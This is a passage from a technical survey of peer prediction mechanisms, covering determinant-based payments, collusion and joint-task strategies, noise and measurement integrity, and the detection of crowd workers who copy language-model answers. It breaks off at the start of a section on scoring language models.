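On average, these amounts equal the three terms of the expanded square in the formula. The rule checks only whether each person repeats an answer, so Alice and Bob can have different answer options. Unlike the two-question mechanisms, it doesn't require knowing which answers go together.

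The guarantee covers lies in which Alice, on each question, either relabels her answer, perhaps choosing the relabelling at random, or gives an answer that ignores her signal. If she relabels with probability λ, she earns at most λ² of the honest payment, whatever Bob does. Answers that ignore her signal contribute nothing, because every column of the Delta matrix sums to zero. Relabelling only rearranges the rows, and averaging several rearrangements can't increase the sum of squares.

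Every yes/no strategy is a mixture of this kind. QMI then equals 4(det U)², so the rule is just another way to pay squared DMI. With three or more options, the guarantee no longer covers merging answers. Kong's counterexample has the following probabilities (the labels are added here):

| | Bob: no | Bob: yes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: bland** | 3/12 | 1/12 |
| **Alice: good** | 0 | 4/12 |
| **Alice: salty** | 3/12 | 1/12 |

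If Alice writes "bland" for every salty meal, her expected payment rises from 1/12 to 1/9. The two answers imply the same forecast of Bob's answer, so merging them loses no information about it. The payment rises because squaring gives a lower total when a pattern is split over two rows, since two halves squared add up to only half of the whole squared.

This is a serious weakness for rating scales. In the earlier example where Alice gives star ratings and Bob says "yes" or "no", honest ratings earn her 3.2 cents on average, but she earns 5.8 cents if she reports her twos as ones and her threes and fours as fives. The rule therefore suits a designer mainly worried about random clicking, but not one who needs five distinct grades.

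### Dividing by waiting

Merging stops being profitable if the squares in each row are divided by how often Alice gives that answer:

Σ (U(x, y) − P(x)P(y))² / P(x)

This is the squared change that Alice's answer makes to the forecast of Bob's answer, averaged over her answers. It also equals the average improvement in the forecast's quadratic score. In the running example, a forecaster who knows Alice's answer scores 64 cents on average, and one who knows only how often Bob says "yes" scores 62.5 cents. Alice's answers are therefore worth 1.5 cents.

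Every proper scoring rule gives a measure of this kind, and the logarithmic rule gives Shannon information. Kong and Schoenebeck defined these measures in 2016, under the name Bregman mutual information, but their mechanism needed infinitely many questions.

Alice can't raise such a measure by lying, because a forecaster with garbled information can't do better on average than one with the original. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, any lie that changes the forecasts lowers the measure. In the animal example, writing "ape" for every monkey lowers the quadratic measure from 0.1255 to 0.1225 but raises QMI by almost a third.

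The division by P(x) means that the formula is not a polynomial. But an answer that Alice gives with probability P(x) takes 1/P(x) questions on average to come up again, so a mechanism can divide by waiting. Aznag and colleagues' simpler procedure works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob answer one question.
2. They continue until Alice repeats her first answer.
3. Alice receives $1 if Bob's answers to the first and last questions match, and loses $1 if his answers to the first and second match.

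Alice gave the same answer to the first and last questions, so Bob's answers to them are two independent draws from the forecast that her answer implies. The probability that they match is the sum of that forecast's squared probabilities. The second question was not selected in this way, so the deduction measures how often Bob's answers match in general. The difference is the gain in quadratic score.

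The expected number of questions is one more than the number of answers that Alice uses, which makes three for yes/no questions and six for star ratings. A faster version needs at most three on average, however many options there are:

1. Alice and Bob answer two questions.
2. If either of them changes their answer, the survey ends. Alice loses $1 if Bob gave the same answer twice, and otherwise receives nothing.
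3. If both repeat their answers, they continue until Alice gives hers once more. She receives $1 for each question after the second, minus $1.

The first two questions produce a double match too rarely by a factor of P(x), and the length of the wait corrects for this. Alice and Bob answer 2.64 questions on average. The average reaches three only when Alice's answer always reveals Bob's.

The table compares what Alice expects to earn for honest answers in three populations from earlier sections. The first payment column gives her expected payment for the smallest possible batch.

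| Population | Exact guarantee, fixed number of questions | QMI, four questions | Quadratic score, varying number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob's restaurants (yes/no) | 0.6 cents | 0.6 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Three options, one row a blend of the others | 0 | 1.2 cents | 3.7 cents |
| Alice gives stars, Bob says "yes" or "no" | 0 | 3.2 cents | 16 cents |

Bob's payment comes from the same procedure with the roles swapped, and in the last population he expects 6.4 cents. Each measure only prevents people from raising their own payment by lying, so Alice can still earn more when Bob merges "ape" and "monkey", as in the example from the first section.

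### Why no fixed number is enough

Aznag and colleagues prove that no measure based on a scoring rule has an exact version with a fixed number of questions, unless the measure is always zero. The proof considers an answer that Alice gives with a tiny probability δ. The chance that it appears twice in a batch of fixed size is proportional to δ², which is negligible compared with the chance that it appears once. When it appears once, only one of Bob's answers is paired with it. To first order, the average payment can therefore depend only linearly on Bob's probabilities.

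A forecast's score must be a nonlinear function of those probabilities, because under a linear score the gains and losses from extra information would always cancel out. A procedure of varying length avoids the problem by continuing until the rare answer appears again.

The same theorem rules out an exact version with a maximum length. If a survey always ends by the hundredth question, for example, its average payment is a polynomial, so it can't reproduce the measure exactly. A high maximum might change the average only slightly, but the guarantee would be approximate.

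### What a long run means in practice

For Alice and Bob, the faster procedure goes beyond ten questions in about one survey in 300, and beyond twenty in one in 5,500. Long surveys can become much longer when some answers are rare. Suppose two people check images for content that appears in one image in a hundred, and they always agree. Under the faster procedure, one survey in 10,000 begins with two images that contain it. That survey then continues for another 100 images on average and pays about $99. The expected payment for honest answers is only 2 cents, and half of it comes from these surveys.

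Under the simpler procedure, one survey in a hundred begins with such an image and also needs about 100 more, but no payment or loss exceeds $1. Its payments are also less noisy in the restaurant example, where their standard deviation is 27 times the mean, compared with 70 times for the faster procedure. The faster procedure therefore saves about a third of a question on average but makes payments much less predictable.

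A real survey would need a large stock of similar tasks and respondents willing to continue well past the advertised average. Aznag and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of tasks is more practical, because respondents want to know how much work they are being paid for and the operator has a limited supply of tasks.

The faster procedure also gives Alice an obvious way to cheat. If she says "yes" twice and then receives a third question, she knows that the survey will continue until she says "yes" again. She can then keep saying "no" and earn another dollar per question for as long as she likes. The guarantee doesn't cover this strategy because it assumes consistent strategies. In the simpler procedure, the payment doesn't grow with the number of questions, but Aznag and colleagues leave open whether other inconsistent strategies could exploit it.

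### The least noisy estimate of squared DMI

A designer who keeps the determinant mechanism can still reduce its noise by averaging the payment over every order of the questions. Aznag and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of questions, the averaged rule has the lowest variance of all unbiased rules in every population. It also has the least spread by any other convex measure, meaning one that gives extreme payments more than proportional weight. Berrett and Samworth have a similar result for QMI, whose best estimator averages the four-question formula over all ordered choices of four observations.

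For yes/no questions, let a be the number of questions to which both say "yes", d the number to which both say "no", and b and c the numbers of the two kinds of disagreement. The best estimate of 16(det U)² from T questions is

16 × [a(a − 1)d(d − 1) + b(b − 1)c(c − 1) − 2abcd] / [T(T − 1)(T − 2)(T − 3)]

Suppose Alice and Bob review ten restaurants. They both like six and both dislike two. Of the remaining two, Alice likes only the first and Bob likes only the second. The bracket in the numerator is 6 × 5 × 2 × 1 + 0 − 2 × 6 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 36, and the denominator is 5,040, so each receives 16 × 36/5,040 ≈ 0.114.

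On the same scale, Kong's rule with two parts of five questions could pay Alice and Bob from −0.24 to 0.36 for these answers, depending on how the questions are divided. Of the 252 possible divisions, 40 would leave them owing money. The average payment over all 252 is 0.114.

The improvement matters most for small batches. The table gives the standard deviation of the payment, as a multiple of its mean, for the honest diners in the running example.

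| Questions | Two equal parts | Averaged over all orders |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29 | 21 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

In most populations, the variance eventually falls in proportion to 1/T. It falls in proportion to 1/T² in special cases, such as two people who always agree and like exactly half of the restaurants. No unbiased rule for a fixed batch can improve on the last column, so the remaining noise comes from estimating this measure from so few answers.

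### Stopping early

Sometimes the first few answers determine the payment. If Alice and Bob both say "yes" to the first three restaurants, the best four-question rule pays nothing whatever they say about the fourth, so the designer can stop after three.

Stopping as soon as the payment is certain reduces the average number of questions to at most 3.75. Alice and Bob stop after three questions about 65% of the time and answer 3.35 on average. Stopping early doesn't change the payment for any set of answers, so the incentives stay the same for respondents with consistent strategies.

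Aznag and colleagues use the saved questions to reduce the noise by running the best five-question rule on some batches, and they stop that rule early too. If one batch in five uses it, the average number of questions stays below four in every population, but for Alice and Bob the standard deviation falls only from 21 to 20 times the mean.

The designer can easily lower the average number of questions if payments may vary more. The designer can ask nine respondents in ten a single question and pay them nothing, then run the four-question rule on the rest and multiply their payments by ten. The average falls to 1.3 questions and the expected payment stays the same, but the standard deviation of the payment rises to 68 times its mean.

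## Respondents who read all the questions before answering (2016–2026)

The guarantees so far, including the lower bound of 2C questions, concern respondents who apply one rule to each task separately, which Kong calls a memoryless strategy. Real respondents often see a whole batch of tasks before they answer any of them. Frongillo gives the examples of students who receive all their peer grading at once and conference reviewers who try not to reject every paper they were sent. Zhang and Schoenebeck add in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies* (2023) that people taking multiple-choice tests avoid giving the same letter five times in a row, even when they believe it is correct. In such joint-task strategies, each report may depend on the signals for all the tasks.

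### Why shuffling seemed to be enough

The usual justification for assuming consistent strategies is a result by Shnayder and colleagues that, with shuffled tasks and linear payments, a varying strategy earns the same as its average. Suppose Alice is honest about the first half of her list and says "yes" to the rest. Bob's list has a different order, so each of Alice's two rules is paired with each of Bob's rules equally often. On average, every pair of reports is as common as if Alice had tossed a coin at each restaurant to choose between her rules. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, both versions earn Alice 3.75 cents, half the honest payment.

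The determinant mechanism isn't linear, because it multiplies the determinants of two parts of the batch. If Alice is honest about the two restaurants in one part and says "yes" to both in the other, the second determinant is zero and she earns nothing. If she tosses a coin for each restaurant instead, she earns 0.14 cents on average.

Even for linear payments, the result covers only rules that ignore Alice's opinions of the other tasks, though her rule may change with a task's position in her list. The equivalence that Zheng and colleagues proved for scoring mechanisms has the same restriction.

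### Using one task to answer another

Zhang and Schoenebeck showed that this restriction matters for Correlated Agreement. In a computer search of random distributions with three answer options, they found cases where Alice gains by comparing tasks, even though Bob is honest and the designer shuffles the tasks.

The following example works in the same way. Alice and Bob label the same two blurred photographs, and Bob's answers depend on what Alice sees:

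| | Bob: fox | Bob: bird | Bob: wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice sees a fox** | 36% | 20% | 44% |
| **Alice sees a bird** | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| **Alice sees a wolf** | 22% | 6% | 72% |
| **All photographs** | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Each label is positively correlated only with itself, so only identical answers count as matches. The designer picks one photograph at random. Alice earns $1 if her label for it matches Bob's label for the same photograph, and loses $1 if her label matches his label for the other photograph.

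If Alice sees a fox and knows nothing about the other photograph, answering "fox" earns her 36 − 25 = 11 cents on average and answering "wolf" loses her 6 cents. But if she has seen a bird in the other photograph, she knows that Bob is unlikely to have written "wolf" there. She then does best by calling the fox a wolf, which earns her 44 − 12 = 32 cents, while answering "fox" earns her only 36 − 20 = 16 cents.

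The problem is that Alice has information about the task that determines her penalty. Zhang and Schoenebeck remove it as follows:

1. Each respondent receives the tasks in a separate random order.
2. The designer picks one task that both answered and another that only Bob answered.
3. Alice receives the score of her answer to the shared task paired with Bob's answer to it, minus the score of her same answer paired with Bob's answer to the other task.

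Alice can now learn nothing about either of Bob's two answers from her opinions of her other tasks, so she can't use those opinions to raise her expected payment. The change keeps a mechanism's existing guarantees for consistent strategies, and it makes honesty a best reply among all joint-task strategies when the peer is honest. It works for Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, Correlated Agreement, and Schoenebeck and Yu's learned scores, but not for the determinant mechanism, which doesn't score one answer at a time.

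Bob, however, sees both of the tasks that determine Alice's payment, and could choose his answers by comparing them. The repaired mechanisms therefore don't guarantee that two people who both use joint-task strategies can't earn more than honest respondents. For that, Zhang and Schoenebeck designed the Matching Agreement mechanism. Let i be Alice's answer to the shared task, j Bob's answer to it, and k his answer to the task that Alice didn't see. The designer compares

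U(i, j)P(k) with U(i, k)P(j)

where P gives the overall frequencies of Bob's signals. The left-hand side is the probability of these three answers if j belongs to the shared task, and the right-hand side is the probability if k does. Alice earns $1 if the left-hand side is larger, loses $1 if it is smaller, and receives nothing if they are equal. In the restaurant example, suppose Alice says "yes", and Bob says "yes" about the shared restaurant and "no" about the other. Then 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 exceeds 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125, so Alice earns $1. Honest diners expect 7.5 cents, the same as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism.

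Swapping Bob's two answers reverses the sign of the payment, and shuffling keeps him from knowing which task is shared. For each set of three signals, the expected payment is therefore half the difference between the two sides, multiplied by a score between −1 and 1. Honest answers always give a score with the right sign, so no joint-task strategies can earn more. If either person's answers ignore the signals, the differences cancel and the expected payment is zero.

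The designer must know which side is larger for every combination of answers. If the designer estimates this from the reports, the guarantee becomes approximate, and the number of tasks needed is of the same order as for Correlated Agreement with estimated signs.

### Why honesty survives in the determinant mechanism

When the peers use consistent strategies, no joint-task strategy beats honesty. Frongillo's proof is simplest for four yes/no questions in two parts. Suppose Bob is honest, so he says "yes" to 80% of the restaurants Alice likes and 60% of those she dislikes. There are three cases for each part:

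- If Alice gives both restaurants the same report, the determinant is zero.
- If she has the same opinion of both, Bob is as likely to say "yes" then "no" as "no" then "yes". The average determinant is zero whatever she reports.
- If she likes only one and gives different reports, the average determinant is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2 when her reports are honest and −0.2 when she reverses them.

Once Alice's opinions are fixed, the two determinants are independent, so her expected payment is the product of their averages. If she likes exactly one restaurant in each part, she expects 4 cents if she is honest in both parts or reverses her answers in both, and −4 cents if she reverses them in only one. Honesty is therefore optimal for every set of opinions she might have. This doesn't depend on Bob being honest, because any consistent strategy of his only replaces 0.2 with another number, and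 that number is squared in Alice's expected payment when she is honest.

The same proof shows how weak the incentive can be. In the running example, Alice likes exactly one restaurant in each part in only 14% of batches. In the other 86%, every set of reports has the same expected payment. Suppose she always recommends exactly half of the four restaurants, changing as few answers as necessary. She never needs to change an answer in the batches where her reports affect her expected payment, so she loses nothing, although she misreports more than a quarter of her opinions on average. This strategy lowers her expected payment when batches are longer. If there are ten restaurants in each part and she likes seven of them but recommends only five, her expected payment falls by about half.

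These ties are also fragile. Frongillo and colleagues had found that the result fails when opinions are finer than the possible reports, which led Frongillo to undertake the proof. Suppose Alice's impressions of four essays are 10, −10, −10 and −1, and she is supposed to report "high" for anything above zero. If she reports honestly, the last two essays both get "low" and that part's determinant is zero. But she thinks her peer is more likely to report "high" for the −1 than for the −10, so she does better by grading on a curve and reporting "high" for the fourth essay.

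Frongillo's theorem covers any number of answer options and any batch of at least 2C questions, but more options create more ties. With three labels, Alice can answer honestly in one part of the batch and, in the other, write "monkey" for apes, "leopard" for monkeys and "ape" for leopards. This rotation amounts to two swaps, so it doesn't change the sign of the determinant or reduce her payment. No single relabelling of the whole batch can undo it. To use it safely, she must know which tasks are in which part, so the designer has a reason to keep the division secret.

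### A pattern that pays more than honesty

If Bob doesn't use a consistent strategy, honesty may no longer be Alice's best reply. In Frongillo's counterexample, Alice and Bob always have the same opinion and like half of all restaurants. Bob ignores his opinions and answers "yes", "no", "yes", "no". If Alice is honest, each part's determinant is 1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Both the determinant and her payment average zero. If she copies Bob's pattern, both determinants are 1 and she earns $1 every time. The mechanism is therefore not dominantly truthful against joint-task strategies.

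It isn't informed truthful either. When both respondents are honest, each determinant is 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, so each respondent expects 25 cents. When both follow the pattern, they each earn $1 without visiting a single restaurant. No one can earn more than that from four questions, so neither gains by deviating alone. The gap is larger for the diners in the running example, who expect about half a cent each when they are honest. A designer who multiplied payments by 178 to raise that honest payment to $1 would pay the colluders $178 each.

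Respondents can follow a fixed pattern without reading ahead. The pattern breaks the assumption of consistent strategies because Bob applies "always yes" to some tasks and "always no" to others. With more options or longer batches, any agreed pattern that includes every answer in both parts has a similar effect.

The table compares the mechanisms, assuming that the designer has the knowledge each one needs.

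| Mechanism | Honesty is a best reply to an honest peer | No joint-task strategies pay more than honesty by all |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated Agreement, penalty from a task Alice also answers | Not always, with three or more options | No |
| The same, penalty from a task Alice never sees | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Matching Agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Determinant mechanism | Yes | No, if respondents can coordinate on particular tasks |

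### What a designer can do

Frongillo's collusion works only if Alice and Bob know which question is which. If the designer shuffles the four restaurants separately for each of them, their patterns line up only by chance, and they earn nothing on average. If they can't recognise the restaurants, shuffling makes the mechanism informed truthful again for four yes/no questions. When Alice has the same opinion of both restaurants in a part, any difference in how she reports on them is equally likely to go either way, so gains and losses cancel. In the remaining batches, dishonesty can only multiply the honest payment by a number between −1 and 1. The same is true for Bob.

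Shuffling doesn't make truthfulness a dominant strategy again. Suppose that whenever Bob likes exactly two of the four restaurants, he randomly picks one he liked and one he disliked and swaps his answers about them. In the running example, if Alice answers honestly, she then loses 0.28 cents on average and would do better to say "yes" to everything.

Shuffling also fails if respondents can recognise the tasks, since they can put the restaurants in alphabetical order before applying their pattern. A random, secret division into parts helps only a little. In Frongillo's example, it reduces the colluders' average payment from $1 to 67 cents, still more than the 25 cents for honesty. Averaging over all orders of the questions, as Aznag and colleagues recommend for reducing noise, gives colluders the same 67 cents.

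The designer can also show tasks one at a time and not let respondents revise their answers. Alice then can't adjust an answer based on later tasks, but she still remembers earlier ones. In the photograph example, she could still call the fox a wolf if she saw the bird first. Respondents could also still answer in a fixed pattern, so the designer must shuffle the tasks as well. One drawback is that graders can no longer compare essays before deciding on a standard, or correct an early grade that turns out to be too harsh. Where reviewers receive all their papers together, the designer would have to hand them out one at a time instead.

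If the penalty comes from a task the respondent never sees, she can read and compare all the tasks she was given before answering. In the smallest version, Alice and Bob share one task and each has another of their own, so the designer needs three tasks and gets two opinions on only one of them. The larger drawback is that Correlated Agreement and Matching Agreement, unlike the determinant mechanism, need prior knowledge for an exact guarantee.

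## How the payments behave with noisy data and low effort (2016–2025)

The guarantees so far cover average payments and assume respondents have one opinion per task and care only about that average. A student whose grade depends on a single batch of essays will also want to know whether careful graders actually receive more than careless ones.

### Do better graders earn more?

Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, define measurement integrity as how closely the payments people actually receive track the quality of their answers. They see it as a matter of fairness, since an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F aren't the same as a B.

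They simulated classes of 500 students who differed in generosity and effort. Each student graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10, and the simulations measured a student's quality by how close their grades were to the true grades, in squared distance. The simplest payment rules did best, including one that penalised each grade for its squared distance from the average of the four graders' grades. Over a semester of up to 15 assignments, that rule's payments came to correlate almost perfectly with quality. Most peer prediction mechanisms ranked graders less accurately than paying for agreement alone did. The exceptions were two versions of Schoenebeck and Yu's learned scores based on a statistical model of grading that included each student's generosity, instead of on counts of answer pairs.

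The determinant mechanism paid everyone zero, because 11 possible grades require 22 shared submissions and the students had four. To make it work, Burrell and Schoenebeck reduced the grades to "below 7" and "7 or above" and had groups of four students grade the same four submissions. In one test, half of 100 students worked harder than the rest, and Burrell and Schoenebeck measured how well the payments distinguished the two halves over ten assignments. Among the mechanisms without a statistical model, plain agreement did well and the determinant mechanism did poorly, even though the determinant mechanism is stronger in theory. Four submissions is the smallest batch it can use with two grades, so its payments were at their noisiest.

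The ranking was similar on real grades, with the same five payment rules ranked highest as in the simulation. The data came from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University, each with between 1,586 and 4,080 peer grades. However, some of the "true" grades came from an algorithm that used the peer grades, which may have favoured rules that reward closeness to the consensus. The determinant mechanism could not be tested because the students hadn't graded in fixed groups.

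The rules that measured quality best were also easy to exploit. If the average grade is 7 and a student thinks a submission deserves a 3, her impression is probably too harsh, so reporting a 5 brings her closer to the consensus. Under the squared-distance rule, simulated students who hedged like this rose in the ranking. One of the model-based learned scores, which uses Shannon information, gave almost no advantage to any of the lies tested and still measured quality fairly well.

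These experiments held behaviour fixed, so they can't show whether payments make people work harder. Burrell and Schoenebeck describe a classroom experiment that comes closer to testing this, in which Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca gave students at EPFL, a Swiss university, extra credit for grading quizzes. Students graded more accurately under a version of the Peer Truth Serum, which gives more credit for agreement on rare answers, than under simpler reward schemes. The experiment didn't establish whether they worked harder or just reported more honestly.

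### Comparing peer prediction with checking answers

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, measure a mechanism's performance by comparing it with checking a random share of the questions against the truth. A mechanism that does as well as checking 40% of the questions has a spot-check equivalence of 40%.

Two measures of a payment method's performance are measurement integrity and sensitivity. Sensitivity is how much a respondent's average score rises per unit of effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. Under certain assumptions, including normally distributed scores and many respondents, each measure provably determines the other.

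When two workers compete for one prize, noisier scores mean the prize must be larger to induce the same effort. Suppose the quality of each worker's answers equals her effort plus random variation with variance 1, and her score equals that quality plus measurement noise with variance σ². Sensitivity and measurement integrity then both equal 1/√(1 + σ²), and the prize needed to induce a given effort is proportional to √(1 + σ²). Compared with noiseless scores, measurement noise with variance 3 halves both measures and doubles the prize.

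Xu and colleagues also simulated 50 workers who each answered 50 of 500 questions with four options, using error rates from a dataset of labelled tweets. Each worker earned a fixed amount for every other worker she outscored. When workers made an effort on 60% of questions and guessed the rest, plain agreement and the Peer Truth Serum did better than checking 60% of the answers. Correlated Agreement and plug-in mutual information were equivalent to checking slightly under 50%. All of them did much worse when effort was low, because careless peers' answers are a poor basis for judging a worker's. Giving each worker more questions helped the mechanisms that estimate how answers are related, but not the two that pay for matches.

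The determinant mechanism was again too noisy to do well. But two workers in this simulation shared only about four questions on average, and the mechanism requires eight when there are four answer options. The simulation also assumed honest reports, so the results for plain agreement don't reflect that it encourages people to hide minority opinions.

### Cheap cues that everyone can see

As the example of essays graded by length showed, people who base their answers on the same easy-to-spot cue can earn more under Correlated Agreement than people who do the work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argued that this problem affects peer prediction in general and can make it worse than useless.

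The data processing inequality protects against lies based on Alice's opinion, but not against reports based on something else, such as an essay's length. Under the determinant mechanism, two people who sort four essays by length into equal halves expect to be paid 25 cents, compared with about half a cent for honest graders whose opinions are related in the same way as Alice's and Bob's views of restaurants.

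Gao and colleagues prove that no detail-free mechanism based only on reports can guarantee that careful, honest grading is the best-paid equilibrium, because the designer can't tell which signal the reports describe. In one class, quality might be the signal that takes effort to observe and length the shared cue, while in another the statistical patterns of the two could be reversed. The mechanism would pay for the same pattern in both classes, whether it came from quality or length.

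Gao and colleagues suggest having a teaching assistant grade some essays. The simplest version pays students for matching the assistant's grades on those essays and a flat fee on the rest. A hybrid version replaces the flat fee with peer prediction. They show that the hybrid can require the assistant to grade more essays than the simplest version does, even though it seems to use more information.

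Suppose half of the essays are good, and a student who reads an essay judges it correctly 80% of the time. Reading an essay costs the student 10 cents in effort. Half of the essays are long, and length is unrelated to quality. The assistant is always right, and a student earns $1 for matching the assistant on a checked essay. On average, a student who reads earns 30 cents more per checked essay than one who judges by length. If unchecked essays pay a flat fee, checking one essay in three is therefore enough to cover the effort of reading.

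If unchecked essays instead pay $1 for agreeing with a peer, careful graders agree 68% of the time and those who use length always agree. Everyone using length therefore earns 32 cents more per unchecked essay. For honest grading by everyone to pay at least as much, the share of checked essays p must satisfy

30p ≥ 10 + 32(1 − p)

which means checking 68%. Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism gives the same answer, because its deduction averages 50 cents in both cases.

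Xu and colleagues reply that the share of essays that must be checked depends on the size of the payments, which Gao and colleagues held fixed. If matching the assistant paid $10, a flat fee for the rest would require checking only one essay in 30 (about 3%). The hybrid would still require checking 13%, so in this example higher pay reduces both figures but the hybrid's remains higher.

The theorem applies when shared use of the cue pays more than honesty even if effort is free and nobody checks. Xu and colleagues' more important reply is that this already amounts to assuming a spot-check equivalence of zero. If students disagreed about the cue so often that those using it matched on only 60% of essays, the hybrid would need to check 9% of them, far fewer than with a flat fee. Xu and colleagues also prefer contests, which they say usually buy more effort for the same money than payments that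 add up question by question.

Xu and colleagues still consider shared cues a serious problem. People who label chatbot answers for AI training, for example, can judge how authoritative an answer sounds more easily than whether it is true. In 2018, Kong and Schoenebeck proposed a mechanism that also pays careful respondents for predicting the answers of less careful ones. It assumes that more careful respondents know everything that less careful ones know.

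### Workers who copy a language model

A designer who can observe the cue can also correct for it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) considers workers who paste questions into a language model and submit its answers. The designer can ask a model the same questions and reward only agreement between workers that the model's answers don't explain.

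Their mechanism runs Correlated Agreement separately within each group of questions to which the model gave the same answer. Each group has its own score table, and the penalty comes from another question in the same group. A worker's final score is the average over the groups, weighted by group size.

Suppose workers label comments as toxic or not, and a model calls half of them toxic. Under ordinary Correlated Agreement, two workers who copy the model expect to earn 50 cents per question. The new rule compares answers only within one group, where the copied answers are all the same, so the gain and the loss cancel. Honest workers still earn money if they agree about which comments the model misjudged.

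A model may answer the same question differently each time. The strongest guarantee therefore requires that, once the designer's copy of the answers is known, a cheater's copy adds almost no information about the truth or other cheaters' copies. No strategy can then gain more than a small amount, even one that combines a worker's own opinion with the model's. A weaker assumption is enough against workers who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess on the others. Given the designer's copy, two honest workers' answers must still be more closely related than two cheaters' answers or a cheater's and an honest worker's.

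Zhang and colleagues tested both assumptions on 3,459 social media comments, labelled for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and on 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. They used five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The strong assumption failed because two sets of answers from the same model remained related even after accounting for a third set from that model. The weak assumption generally held when the designer and the cheaters used the same model, but when they used different models, much of the dependence often remained.

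They then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common answer. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, averaged over different mixtures of cheaters.

| Labels | Plain agreement | Correlated Agreement | Conditioned version |
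|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The improvement was large only for the last task, where the tenth percentile across mixtures was 0.77 for the conditioned version and 0.43, worse than chance, for ordinary Correlated Agreement. When there were no copiers, a standard statistical method for estimating workers' error rates often did better. In most cases, having the model's answers to half of the questions was enough to outperform ordinary Correlated Agreement.

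These results measure only detection, since nobody received the payments, and every original worker was counted as honest. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. The better a model predicts human answers, the less agreement between honest workers remains for the mechanism to reward.

### When people don't maximise their average score

Letter grades and bonuses with a cut-off can undo the usual guarantees. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* illustrates this with the Peer Truth Serum, which pays one divided by an answer's overall frequency when two answers match. In the restaurant example, a match on "yes" pays $1.33 and a match on "no" pays $4. Alice earns $1.20 on average if she is honest and $1 if she always says "no". But she gets the $4 match 10% of the time if she is honest and 25% of the time if she always says "no". If she received a bonus only for scores above $2, she would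 do better by always saying "no".

Someone who wants to avoid a low score can do better by always giving the same answer than by answering honestly. With two questions, Correlated Agreement gives Alice its lowest score, −1, in 4.5% of batches if she is honest, and never if she repeats one answer. The determinant mechanism has the same weakness, since repeating one answer guarantees a score of zero while honesty sometimes produces a negative one.

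A mechanism is stochastically dominant truthful if, when Bob is honest, lying never gives Alice a better chance of reaching any given score than honesty does. Equivalently, honesty is her best choice under every reward that rises with the score, including a bonus for reaching a cut-off.

Any truthful mechanism with bounded scores can meet this standard by paying through a lottery. The designer rescales the score to a probability between 0 and 1, and Alice wins a fixed prize with that probability. Only two outcomes are possible, so the strategy with the highest average score also gives her the best chance of winning. Miller and colleagues had suggested such lotteries for people who dislike risk. But a single lottery discards most of the information in a long batch. For plain agreement on 100 questions, it makes the score one-tenth as sensitive to effort.

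Splitting the batch into small groups, running a lottery for each and averaging the results recovers part of the loss. Using K groups makes the score √K times as sensitive as using one group.

The paper also proposes Enforced Agreement, a mechanism for yes/no questions that needs no lottery. The designer decides in advance how many of Alice's answers will count as "yes" and how many as "no". If she gives too many of one kind, the designer flips randomly chosen ones until the numbers fit. The designer then pays her for each answer that matches Bob's. In the restaurant example, a "yes" matches Bob's answer 80% of the time if Alice liked the restaurant and 60% if she didn't. A "no" matches 40% of the time if she disliked it and 20% if she liked it. Because the totals are fixed, lying can only replace better chances of a match with worse ones. This works whenever the two respondents' opinions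 are positively correlated, but generally fails when a question has three or more possible answers.

The next table shows sensitivity, as the paper defines it, for honest diners in the running example who answer 100 questions. The lotteries use single questions for the Peer Truth Serum, pairs for Correlated Agreement and groups of four for the determinant mechanism.

| Mechanism | Original sensitivity | Sensitivity with the stronger guarantee |
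|---|---|---|
| Enforced Agreement, 75 "yes" and 25 "no" | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Enforced Agreement, 50 of each | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Peer Truth Serum | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Correlated Agreement | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Determinant mechanism | 1.6 | 0.06 |

With 100 shared yes/no questions, the determinant mechanism is about as sensitive as competing mechanisms, so its poor results in the simulations are partly due to short batches of questions. Paying by lottery makes it almost useless, because its scores are usually close to zero relative to their possible extremes.

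In the paper's tests on yes/no questions, Enforced Agreement was the most sensitive mechanism that met the stronger standard, except when the two answers were almost equally common. In a simulation with 50 workers, Enforced Agreement with a bonus for roughly the top quarter of scores induced effort at lower cost than the other mechanisms, including those that paid in proportion to the score, and the advantage grew with the effort required. With four answer options, the Peer Truth Serum with lotteries was the most sensitive.

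The stronger standard covers only lies by one person. If 75 answers are set to "yes" and Bob says "yes" to everything, Alice matches him 75 times whatever she reports, compared with about 69 times if both are honest. Setting 50 answers to each option removes this particular advantage.

Contests remain an open problem. Respondents' scores are correlated, so a lie that lowers Alice's score could still improve her chance of beating someone else. So even stochastic dominance doesn't guarantee honesty under the rank-based payments that Xu and colleagues used.

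## Scoring and training language models with peer prediction (2024–2026)

People who train or test language models increasingly face answers they can't check. They usually rely on a judge, either a person or another model, but judges can reward answers that only look good. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, added the same empty sentences to every answer in a set, and a GPT-4o judge gave the longer versions higher scores. Peer prediction is another way to rank models or reward them in training, with other models or people as the peers.

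### From answer counts to predicted probabilities

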